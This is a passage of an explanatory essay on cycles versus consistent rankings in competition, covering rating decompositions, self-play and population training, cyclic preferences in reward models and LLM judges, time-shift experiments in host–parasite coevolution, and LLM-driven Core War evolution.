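3. Divide the sum of squares of this residual by that of the margins. This gives 27/83, so the cyclic share is 33%.

If some pairs have played more often than others, each squared difference gets a weight equal to the number of games, and the ratings come from solving a set of linear equations. If some pairs have never played, every triangle may pass the test while a longer loop fails.

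The ratings fit A's games perfectly, but they are wrong about B and D. They put B 200 points above D, which implies that B wins 76% of their games against each other, but B wins 36%. A cyclic share of 33% therefore doesn't mean that the ratings are right two thirds of the time.

The cyclic share also depends on how one measures a margin. Jiang and colleagues ranked six films from Netflix ratings. The share was 0.30 when the margin was the fraction of viewers who preferred one film minus the fraction who preferred the other, and 0.77 when it was the average difference in stars. They report 1.15 for a third measure, which must be an error, since the share cannot exceed 1. The residual also showed which part of the ranking was unreliable. In two triangles that contained *Witness* and *October Sky*, the cyclic effect was about four times the difference between those two films' ratings, and their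 order changed from one method to another.

### Training against the latest opponent

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) extends the split to trained agents, such as neural networks that play Go. Let φ(v, w) be the advantage of an agent with weights v over one with weights w. The transitive part of φ(v, w) is f(v) − f(w), where the rating f(v) is v's average advantage over all opponents. The remainder is the cyclic part, in which every agent's wins and losses average to zero.

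Both parts depend on the set of opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, all three ratings are zero. Adding a second copy of scissors raises rock's rating to ¼ and lowers paper's to −¼, and the transitive part then accounts for 10% of the sum of squared margins, even though the copy introduces no new strategy.

Self-play trains an agent against its own latest version. If the game is purely transitive, this is gradient ascent on f. Training against a fixed opponent would give the same gradient direction, but under Elo's formula the agent would soon win nearly every game and have almost nothing left to learn from. Self-play avoids this problem because the opponent improves at the same pace as the agent.

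In the "disc game" of Balduzzi and colleagues, each agent is a point in a disc, and the advantage of agent v over agent w is φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. An agent at v that follows the gradient of its advantage over a copy of itself, treating the copy as fixed, moves with velocity (v₂, −v₁), which is pure rotation. Each new version beats those from the last half turn and loses to those from the half turn before, and the agent eventually returns to where it started.

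Self-play can still work when the game has a cyclic part. If we add a rating f(v) = −½|v|² to the disc game, the velocity becomes (v₂ − v₁, −v₁ − v₂). This is the earlier spiral, turning clockwise, and it leads to the agent with the highest rating. Self-play fails when the cyclic part outweighs the slope of the ratings along the training path.

Training against a population of opponents helps prevent this. In the four-player table, suppose a learner always switches to the lowest-rated player who beats its current opponent. Starting from C, it switches to B, then D, then back to C. If it must instead beat two opponents at once, it has to choose A, whichever two of these three players it faces.

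Balduzzi and colleagues compare several ways of training agents against a population. One trains each new agent against an equal mix of all earlier ones. Another computes a Nash equilibrium of the payoff table for the existing agents and trains against that mix. In the disc game, this second method stops once three agents surround the centre, because their equilibrium mix is equivalent to the agent at the centre, which no agent can beat. The paper's own method, rectified Nash response, therefore trains each agent in the equilibrium only against those it beats or ties with, so that the agent gets better at exploiting them.

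They tested these methods on two games of dividing limited resources. In one, Colonel Blotto, players spread 10 coins over three areas, and the higher bid takes each area. To compare two populations, they let each side choose its best mix of agents and computed the result. Rectified Nash response did best over a wide range of computing budgets, and the final agent from self-play did worst. When they kept every agent that self-play had produced, it slightly outperformed the other two population methods in Blotto. Much of self-play's weakness in Blotto therefore came from discarding old agents, but in the second game it came last even with every agent kept.

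### Where real games are most cyclic

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that in games people enjoy, strategies at very low and very high skill fall into a nearly consistent ranking, while at middling skill many styles beat one another in cycles.

To measure this, they built about 1,000 agents for each game from standard search algorithms. They changed the search depth to vary skill and the random seed to vary behaviour, and added agents that tried to lose. After playing all the agents against one another, they sorted them by "Nash clustering". The first cluster contains the agents used in an equilibrium of the whole table. They then removed those agents and solved the remaining table to get the second cluster, and so on. A cluster's position in the sequence measures skill, and its size measures how cyclic the game is at that level.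 In the four-player table, the first cluster is A alone and the second contains B, C and D.

Czarnecki and colleagues found that the clusters were largest in the middle in all nine real games they studied, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and a small version of Go. In Blotto, the clusters kept growing toward the top. The result depends on the sample of agents, though. Strong search programs often find the same moves, and the researchers removed duplicates, so some of the narrowing at the top may reflect a lack of variety among the programs. Cluster size also counts the agents in a cycle without measuring how large their advantages over each other are.

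They also prove that enormous cycles exist. Two strategies can use their opening moves to encode identification numbers, look up in a shared table which of them should win, and then play to produce that result. Go leaves room for at least 1,000 bits of this signalling, so it has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. These strategies often lose on purpose, so we can infer little from the proof about the cycles that a serious player would meet.

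The shape implies that a training population must be large enough to cover the styles at its current level. If it contains a whole Nash cluster, any new agent that beats every member belongs to a better cluster. Czarnecki and colleagues tested this by starting with the weakest agents and repeatedly replacing the oldest one with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled in every real game. Above a critical size, almost all runs reached the best agents. No population size was enough in the disc game, while a single agent was enough in a purely transitive game. The critical size is hard to know in advance, but a learner that starts strong, for example by imitating experts, should need fewer opponents.

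### Cyclic preferences and reward models

Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. They first fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) notes that reward models are based on the Bradley–Terry model, which is Elo's formula in different units. Developers who use reward models therefore assume that preferences fit on one scale.

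Suppose people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. If all three pairs appear equally often in the data, the fitted reward model gives the answers equal rewards and predicts 50% for every pair. If nobody compares C with A, the model ranks A first and predicts that people prefer A to C 84% of the time, although they actually prefer C 70% of the time. Training would then favour A because the developers didn't collect comparisons between C and A.

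Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, in 2023. Their preference model takes two answers together and predicts which one people would choose, so it can represent a cycle. The language model then trains toward an equilibrium, a way of answering that no other way beats more than half the time. In the example, the equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time. A penalty for moving away from the initial model damps the rotation, and the learner trains against a blend of its current and initial behaviour. Self-play preference optimization, from 2024, has the model generate several answers and trains it on how often each one wins. Only the average of the models over training is guaranteed to converge, so the models themselves may keep cycling, as in matching pennies.

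An equilibrium depends less than a rating on which comparisons are made, because duplicating an answer doesn't change how often that kind of answer appears. But the preferences still form a cycle. A user sees only one answer, and in the example 70% of people would prefer some other answer to it.

### How often judges produce cycles

Most recent measurements concern language models that developers use as judges because they are cheaper than people. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo compare the answers of three models at a time. Its preferences were non-transitive on 4% of instructions when one model was clearly the best and another clearly the worst, and on 8.5% when all three were similar. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, the rate was 21% to 23% regardless of how similar the models were. Tossing a fair coin for each pair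 would give non-transitive preferences 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was probably close to guessing.

Newer judges also vary widely in how often their preferences form cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 on long answers to questions. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), four judges had overall rates of 0.8% to 4.1%, but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle, and on one document 30% of triples were cyclic. A low average can therefore hide a few documents on which the ranking is meaningless.

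*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a different way of counting and reports a much higher figure, 68% non-transitivity for the judge Qwen2.5-Max. This is the share of answers that belong to at least one non-transitive group, and a group can qualify because of ties. If A beats B while C ties with both, all three answers count. *ELSPR* also records a tie whenever the judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers, so the figure includes a lot of simple inconsistency.

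Cycles that appear on single questions may disappear when results are averaged over many questions. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 models when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions and both orders of the answers. The margins still did not fit one scale exactly, and the ranking changed depending on which model served as the common opponent. Comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley–Terry ratings raised the rank correlation with a leaderboard based on human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%.

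### Telling real cycles from noise

Noise alone can produce cycle rates like these. Suppose three answers have a true order and the judge gets each pair wrong independently with probability e. The verdicts then form a cycle with probability e(1 − e). An error rate of 5% would explain GPT-4o's 4.7%, and 19% would explain Gemini-2.5's 15.3%.

Many of the errors come from the order in which the judge sees the answers. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) presented each pair to judges in both orders and kept only the verdicts that stayed the same. At most 1.7% of the remaining triples were cyclic, and half of the cases studied had none. This filter probably also removes some real cycles, because close comparisons are the most likely to change with the order.

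A better test repeats each comparison many times and estimates how often each side wins. A cycle is then no more certain than the least certain result in it. In the four-player table, suppose each pair plays 100 games. The margins from B to C to D and back to B sum to 900 Elo points, about ten standard errors from zero, so a single scale clearly fails. But the evidence that D really beats B is 64 wins in 100, which is 2.8 standard errors above an even score. Evidence against Elo's formula can therefore be much stronger than evidence for a cycle.

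The opposite mistake is to see a scale in random results. If coin flips decide the direction of every margin, the transitive share still averages 2/n in a complete table of n players, which is half for four players. Luo and Liu (2026), in *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection*, therefore compare the transitive share with what random directions would give. For the four-player table, 22 of the 64 possible combinations of directions give a transitive share at least as large as the observed 67%. If each margin came from a single game, the table would be no evidence of a scale. With many games per pair, the test should flip the result of each game separately, and the same margins could then be strong evidence. A significant result shows that some common scale is present but doesn't rule out cycles, and a non-significant one leaves the question open.

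Chawla and colleagues tested whether noise around one scale could explain the choices of seven language models. They gave each model every pair from sets of 50 items, with four wordings and both orders. If noise of the same kind affects every item's score, choices must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. They measured the average shortfall from this rule and compared it with simulated data from a single scale. Even with the wording and order fixed, the shortfall was larger than chance would explain in every combination of model and task. In one dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman over the athlete.

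One suggested explanation for violations of a single scale is that a model draws on several consistent orderings. If a model follows the orders ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, it prefers A to B two thirds of the time, and likewise B to C and C to A. A mixture of this kind often predicted new choices better than a single scale did. But for Gemma 4 31B the fitted mixture used only one ordering on three of the four tasks, so it cannot explain the violations on those tasks.

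*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) also found that language models' moral choices often fit no single scale under three models of random choice, and cites studies in which people's choices, including moral ones, did fit. A language model can fail such a test without having cyclic values. Two of the tasks that Chawla and colleagues used were factual, such as which of two US cities has more people. A correct scale exists for those questions, and the models violated the rule there too. Errors that depend on the particular pair, and not just on each item's score, would cause such violations even when the quantity being judged has no cycles.

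## Measuring whether an arms race makes absolute progress

A table of wins compares players at one moment, but in an arms race both sides keep changing. A predator that catches half the prey it chases may be far faster than its ancestors or no faster, because the prey have changed too. To find out, researchers have to pit versions from different times against each other, so they need frozen, dormant or stored copies of the earlier ones.

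### The Red Queen hypothesis

The biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed the Red Queen hypothesis in 1973, naming it after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that one must run just to stay in place. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) explains that biologists had pictured natural selection as climbing a hill. A species adapted to surroundings that changed slowly, and its evolution slowed as it neared the top. Van Valen argued that the most important part of a species' surroundings is other species, which also evolve. Each adaptation in one species provokes a counter-adaptation in another, so both keep evolving while their average fitness stays the same.

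Van Valen wanted to explain why, in the fossil record, a group's risk of extinction seemed not to depend on its age. If groups became better at surviving over time, older ones should be less likely to go extinct. Later researchers have questioned the fossil evidence, but the idea of endless mutual adaptation remains in use.

In the evolutionary arms races that Richard Dawkins and John Krebs described in 1979, sharper swords lead to thicker shields, which lead to still sharper swords. A race may end in equilibrium or in the extinction of one side, and Simione and Nolfi (2019) point out that Dawkins and Krebs also considered limit cycles. Selection may also be stronger on one side. Rabbits are under stronger selection for speed than foxes, because a rabbit that loses a chase dies, while the fox only misses a meal. Brockhurst and colleagues expect endless coevolution more often between parasites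 and hosts, where the stakes are more equal.

An arms race escalates if later forms beat all earlier ones, and fluctuates if they beat only recent ones. Escalation is likely when the outcome depends on a difference, such as a predator's speed minus its prey's. An arms race tends to fluctuate when the outcome depends on a match, as when a parasite can infect only hosts with a particular gene variant. Parasites that can infect the most common hosts spread and make those hosts rarer, and then the same happens to whichever hosts become common next. Brockhurst and colleagues add a third pattern, a "chase", in which the victim keeps changing in new ways and the exploiter evolves in response.

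Brockhurst and colleagues use "Red Queen" for all of these patterns, but *The potential for arms race and Red Queen coevolution* uses it only for fluctuation and "arms race" only for escalation.

### Why current success is not enough

Suppose predators and prey start with equal Elo ratings and each gain 100 points every 100 generations. Their ratings stay equal, so predators always win half of their contests with prey from the same generation. The win rate would be the same at any other pace of improvement, as long as both sides shared it.

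Suppose instead that there are two hiding places, and a predator wins if it searches the one where the prey is hiding, as in matching pennies. The two populations adjust like the gradient learners in that game. Each cycle takes 400 generations, and the share of each choice swings between 10% and 90%. Predators' success against current prey rises and falls, but again averages 50% over a full cycle. Success could also rise and fall in an escalating race if the two sides took turns pulling ahead.

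Contests between different generations can distinguish the two cases. In the matching game, a predator's chance of success is ½ + 2ab, where a and b are how far the predators' and prey's shares for one hiding place exceed one half. The predators follow the prey a quarter of a cycle behind, so their average success against prey from u generations earlier is ½ + 0.16 sin(2πu/400).

| Prey that the predators face | Success under escalation | Average success under fluctuation |
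|---|---|---|
| From 400 generations earlier | 91% | 50% |
| From 300 generations earlier | 85% | 34% |
| From 200 generations earlier | 76% | 50% |
| From 100 generations earlier | 64% | 66% |
| From their own time | 50% | 50% |
| From 100 generations later | 36% | 34% |
| From 200 generations later | 24% | 50% |

Escalation produces a steady slope, while fluctuation produces a wave. The two columns are almost the same within 100 generations of the present, so a test that uses only short time shifts cannot tell them apart. A shift of exactly half a cycle would show no effect of time in the fluctuating case, so using several shifts of different lengths is much safer than using one.

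The wave does not always peak in the same place. If the predators are only an eighth of a cycle behind and the test shifts the prey by a third of a cycle, predators do best against prey of their own time, succeeding in 61% of contests, compared with 54% against earlier prey and 35% against later prey. Biologists often look for this peak in the present as the sign of fluctuation.

### Bacteria and viruses

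A time-shift experiment pits one side of a contest against past and future versions of the other. Harrison, Laine and colleagues (2013), in *Rapidly fluctuating environments constrain coevolutionary arms races by impeding selective sweeps*, ran one with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a phage, a virus that infects it. Every two days, or about 7.5 bacterial generations, they moved 1% of each culture into fresh medium. They stored samples at every fourth transfer. To measure the phages' progress, they

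1. took ten colonies of bacteria from transfer 8;
2. streaked each colony across a line of phages from transfer 4, 8 or 12;
3. counted the colonies that stopped growing well where they crossed the line.

They also tested bacteria from different times against phages from one time. Holding one side fixed is necessary because otherwise a change in the result could come from either side. If both sides are escalating, later phages should infect more of the colonies and later bacteria should resist more of the phages. Infectivity and resistance both rose faster in a rich medium than in one with a tenth of the nutrients.

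The shifts covered only about 30 generations each way, so slopes like these could also come from the rising part of a wave. The range of opponents each side can handle is better evidence of escalation. According to *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?*, Buckling and Rainey found that over time the bacteria came to resist a wider range of phages, and the phages came to infect a wider range of bacteria.

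In longer experiments, this escalation slows. Hall and colleagues (2011), in *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection*, combined infection tests with data from a phage gene that affects which bacteria the phage can infect. Resistance and infectivity levelled off at intermediate values, but selection kept favouring different individual types at different times.

Hall and colleagues attribute the levelling off to the growing disadvantage of being a generalist. Resisting each additional phage makes a bacterium less competitive in other ways, and eventually this disadvantage outweighs the benefit of broader resistance. Specialists can then replace one another without average resistance rising further. A shortage of useful mutations does not explain the levelling off, since some populations contained phages that could infect every host or bacteria that could resist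 every phage.

In soil, where nutrients are scarce and resistance reduces fitness more, the contest between the same two species fluctuates from the beginning. Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues (2014) report in *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution* that extra nutrients shift the contest toward escalation. "Arms race" therefore describes one period under one set of conditions, and a short experiment in a nutrient-rich medium will tend to overstate how long progress lasts.

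### Parasites from pond mud

The water flea *Daphnia magna* and *Pasteuria ramosa*, a bacterium that sterilizes it, are among the few species whose wild populations leave a living record of their past. The flea's dormant eggs and the bacterium's spores survive in mud for decades. In *Host–parasite ‘Red Queen’ dynamics archived in pond sediment* (2007), Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues took two cores of mud from a shallow pond in Belgium and cut them into 2 cm layers. Each layer covered two to four years, and the oldest was at most about 39 years old. They hatched water fleas from each layer and exposed them to parasites from the same layer, the layer below and the layer above.

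Parasites from the same layer as the water fleas infected 65% of them on average, compared with 55% for parasites from the layer below (the past) and 57% for those from the layer above (the future). If infectivity had been escalating, the future parasites should have infected the most. The parasites seem to have adapted to the hosts of their time and then lost that adaptation as the hosts changed.

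The pattern is fairly consistent but not overwhelming. Same-layer parasites beat past ones at 10 of 13 depths and future ones at 11 of 13, and the overall effect of time was borderline significant (P = 0.05). The effect was clearer in the core where Decaestecker and colleagues had three parasite samples per layer (P = 0.01), and was not significant on average in the other core, where they had only one. Later genetic work supports the mechanism, since *Rapid evolution of a large structural polymorphism during a bacterial epidemic* describes each water flea clone as either fully resistant or fully susceptible to a given strain.

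Decaestecker and colleagues also simulated hosts and parasites with matching gene variants. In the simulation, parasites from the near future were the most infective, as in the table above. But a layer of mud mixes some 10 to 20 generations of water fleas. When they averaged the simulated infectivity over 11 generations, the peak moved to the present, as in the experiment. Averaging over more generations gradually flattened the fluctuation, so thicker layers could have hidden it completely. An earlier one-year study at another site found no evidence of coevolution.

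Over time, the parasites steadily produced more spores and reduced their hosts' fertility more, even though average infectivity stayed level. These measurements come only from parasites and hosts of the same layer. When the researchers isolated parasites with a standard set of host clones, spore production did not rise over time. The increase may therefore reflect better adaptation to the hosts of their own time rather than an escalation that would make later parasites more harmful to any water flea.

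### Worms and a pathogen

Laboratory populations allow more repetition. In *The genomic basis of Red Queen dynamics during rapid reciprocal host–pathogen coevolution* (2018), Papkou, Guzella and colleagues paired the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* with the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* in 16 separate lines for 23 weekly transfers. Each worm population had 3,000 genetically varied individuals, while all the bacteria came from a single clone. Control populations of each species evolved without the other.

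Both sides improved against a fixed opponent. Coevolved worms had more eggs than control worms when exposed to the original bacteria, and coevolved bacteria outgrew the original strain inside worms.

The time-shift experiment gave a different result. Papkou and colleagues infected worms from transfer 10 with bacteria from transfers 1, 10 and 23. In 10 of the 16 lines, the bacteria from transfer 10 reduced the number of eggs most. If timing made no difference, they would be the most harmful in about a third of the lines, and they would be the most harmful in 10 or more lines about 1.6% of the time. On average, bacteria from transfer 10 also harmed worms of their own time more than earlier or later ones. A repeat with transfers 12 and 22 gave similar results in 12 of the lines.

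These results are compatible because coevolution can improve both sides relative to their common starting point while later changes undo some of the adaptation to intermediate opponents. Testing only against the ancestors would have shown the progress but not the fluctuation.

A time-shift pattern does not show its genetic cause either. In the simplest model of fluctuation, gene variants that spread in one period become rarer in the next. Papkou and colleagues looked for such reversals in six lines and found almost none in the worms. Many variants spread during the first half of the experiment and then stopped, which suggests that selection moved to other genes. In the bacteria, by contrast, the copy number of a small DNA ring carrying a toxin gene had risen by transfer 12 and fallen back by transfer 22. These three time points show only one rise and fall, so a longer record would be needed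 to establish a repeating cycle.

### Grids of champions

Software makes it easy to store past generations, so a researcher can test every generation against every other. In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller introduced a plot showing the results of contests between each generation's best individual and the best opponents from all earlier generations. Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano extended it in 1998 to include later opponents. Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, describe the result as a square grid with one dot per contest, coloured to show the winner.

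In a grid of contests between generations, each column is one generation of predators and each row is one generation of prey. The contests that actually took place during evolution lie along the diagonal. Under perfect escalation, every predator beats all earlier prey and loses to all later prey, so the diagonal separates a triangle of wins from a triangle of losses. Under regular fluctuation, the winner depends on how far apart the generations are, so the grid shows stripes parallel to the diagonal. If only the predators improve, the boundary between wins and losses is vertical.

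Grids from real experiments are usually messier. Miconi and Channon evolved two populations of simulated creatures, built from blocks and controlled by neural networks, that fought over a cube. A full grid for 500 generations would take 250,000 contests, so they used every tenth generation and needed 2,500. In one run, most columns after about generation 120 looked much alike, which suggests that one population had settled on a type of creature and was only refining it. But its champions from around generations 310 and 460 could beat some opponents that champions from nearby generations could not, so this ability had appeared, disappeared and then returned.

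The dominance tournament takes less computation than a full grid. It keeps a list of champions and adds a new one only if it beats every champion already on the list. The list can keep growing even if an early champion that was left off could beat the latest entry, so a growing list is weaker evidence of escalation than a full grid.

All of these tests use opponents from a single evolutionary history. Simione and Nolfi distinguish three kinds of progress, from weakest to strongest: local progress against current opponents, historical progress against past opponents, and global progress against opponents the population has never met. A population can make a weaker kind of progress without making a stronger one.

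### Robots and digital prey

In Nolfi and Floreano's experiments with predator and prey robots, greater historical progress did not always bring greater global progress. In one experiment, each generation competed against the previous generation's best opponent. In another, it also faced earlier champions, a method called a hall of fame. The hall of fame made later robots much better at beating their ancestors' opponents. But Miconi and Channon recount that some of these robots lost to robots that had evolved without it.

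Simione and Nolfi describe cycling, in which populations repeatedly abandon and rediscover similar strategies, as the most common outcome of such experiments. They found no evidence of long-term global progress in earlier experiments.

Progress over a long run is still possible. *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (Wagner, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) reports 30 runs in which predators and prey evolved in Avida, a world of self-copying programs, for about 19,500 prey generations. When prey from different times were tested against predators from the middle of the same run, the earliest prey were attacked most and the latest least. Predators likewise improved steadily against prey from the middle of the run.

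This did not require any single trait to escalate. For part of the run, the prey's use of sensory information hardly changed, but they kept finding behaviours that worked better. The improvement also carried over to competitions for food without predators, where populations that had evolved with predators won a median of 23.5 out of 30 contests against populations that had evolved without them.

### Digital Red Queen

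*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, January 2026) reports the largest recent test of this kind. It uses Core War, a 1984 programming game in which small programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer. A warrior can overwrite any part of that memory, including its opponents' code, and the last warrior running wins. Some warriors scatter destructive instructions, some copy themselves, and some search for opponents before attacking.

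Each run begins with one human-written warrior. In every round, the language model GPT-4.1 mini proposes new warriors and modifies existing ones, and the search looks for one that does well against earlier champions. The score rewards both survival and killing, because at each moment the warriors still running split a fixed number of points. The search keeps its candidates varied by grouping warriors by how many parallel processes they start and how much memory they use, then keeping the best in each group. The winner of the round joins the list of champions and does not change afterward.

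As a baseline, Kumar and colleagues ran a single round against each of 294 human warriors. For 96% of these warriors, at least one of the resulting programs won or tied. But the average program beat or tied only 28% of them, so most were specialists.

They then did 96 runs of many rounds, starting each run from a different human warrior and varying how many past champions a new warrior had to face. To measure progress from outside the arms race, they matched the champions one-on-one against 317 human warriors. A champion's generality is the share of these human warriors that it beats or ties.

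Generality rose over the rounds, whether new warriors faced only the latest champion or up to ten champions. This is good evidence that the warriors improved against opponents outside their own history. One of the strongest warriors described beat 80% of the human-written programs and tied with another 4%.

The champions of separate runs also became more alike in behaviour, which Kumar and colleagues measured as the list of scores against the 317 human warriors. The variation in a numerical summary of the champions' source code stayed about the same, so different programs were arriving at similar results. The convergence is weak, though. It appears only in averages over many runs, and the fitted curve implies that complete convergence would take an exponentially large number of rounds.

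Kumar and colleagues also counted the three-way cycles among the champions. Increasing the past opponents from one to ten reduced these cycles by 77%. They call the ten-opponent version the full method, but they report 1,920 stored collections from 96 runs, which implies 20 rounds per run. If so, the later rounds probably left out the oldest champions.

The 77% drop in cycles also suggests that some Core War programs are better against most opponents, and that facing several opponents at once helps the search find them. In pure rock-paper-scissors, remembering old opponents would not reduce the number of cycles. Suppose the first champion plays rock and each new one makes the best reply to all earlier champions, switching whenever two replies tie. After 20 champions, there are 7 rocks, 7 papers and 6 scissors. The totals are the same if each champion replies only to the latest one, so both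 sequences contain 7 × 7 × 6 = 294 three-way cycles. Remembering old opponents only makes champions repeat a choice for longer before switching.

### Archives turn a moving target into a nearly fixed one

When programs are scored against an archive of past opponents, this kind of progress may not be a product of the arms race. If a new program's score is its average result against t past opponents, and each contest is worth between 0 and 1, adding one more opponent can change the average by at most 1/(t + 1). After 99 opponents, that is one percentage point. The search is then optimizing an almost fixed function, so improvement is no more surprising than in ordinary optimization. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this effect partly explains why behaviour changes more slowly as each run goes on.

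The objection is strong when the archive is complete, but even then the function need not settle, because the steps 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have an infinite sum. Fictitious play in Shapley's game, for example, never settles. Its cycles keep getting longer, so someone watching a short run could easily mistake part of one for convergence. The objection is weaker if the archive keeps only the latest ten champions, because the newest always makes up a tenth of the opposition and the whole archive is replaced every ten rounds.

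The runs with only one opponent are the best evidence against the objection, because their target could change completely each round and generality still rose. But these runs also had a memory, since each round's search started from all the earlier champions. They had many rounds of search too, while the baseline specialists had one. A fairer comparison would run the same amount of search against a fixed set of ten human opponents. Without it, we can't separate the benefit of changing opponents from that of having more opponents and more time.

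### Progress against whom?

Even an outside test measures progress only relative to the opponents in it. Suppose a test set for rock-paper-scissors contains 50 rocks, 30 papers and 20 scissors, and the score is the share of opponents that a strategy beats or ties. Scissors scores 50%, rock 70% and paper 80%. A population that moves from scissors to rock to paper appears to improve steadily, but it is going around a cycle. Its next step is back to scissors, which lowers its score to 50%. With a different mix of opponents, another strategy could score highest.

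The 317 human warriors are a much more varied test, and a rise that appears on average across 96 starting points is unlikely to be part of one shared cycle. But the warriors still reflect only the styles that human players developed and published. If many of them use the same strategy, a program that counters it gets a high score, just as a second copy of scissors raised the rating of rock. Using champions from separate evolutionary runs, as Miconi and Channon propose, avoids dependence on human styles but limits the test to what those runs discovered.

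Results against each opponent are more informative than an average score. In the rock-paper-scissors example, switching from rock to paper raises the score from 70% to 80%, but paper loses to all 20 scissors, which rock had beaten. Under escalation, a later form would keep its ancestors' victories and add new ones. Counting the earlier opponents that a later form no longer beats can therefore reveal a cycle even while the average is rising.
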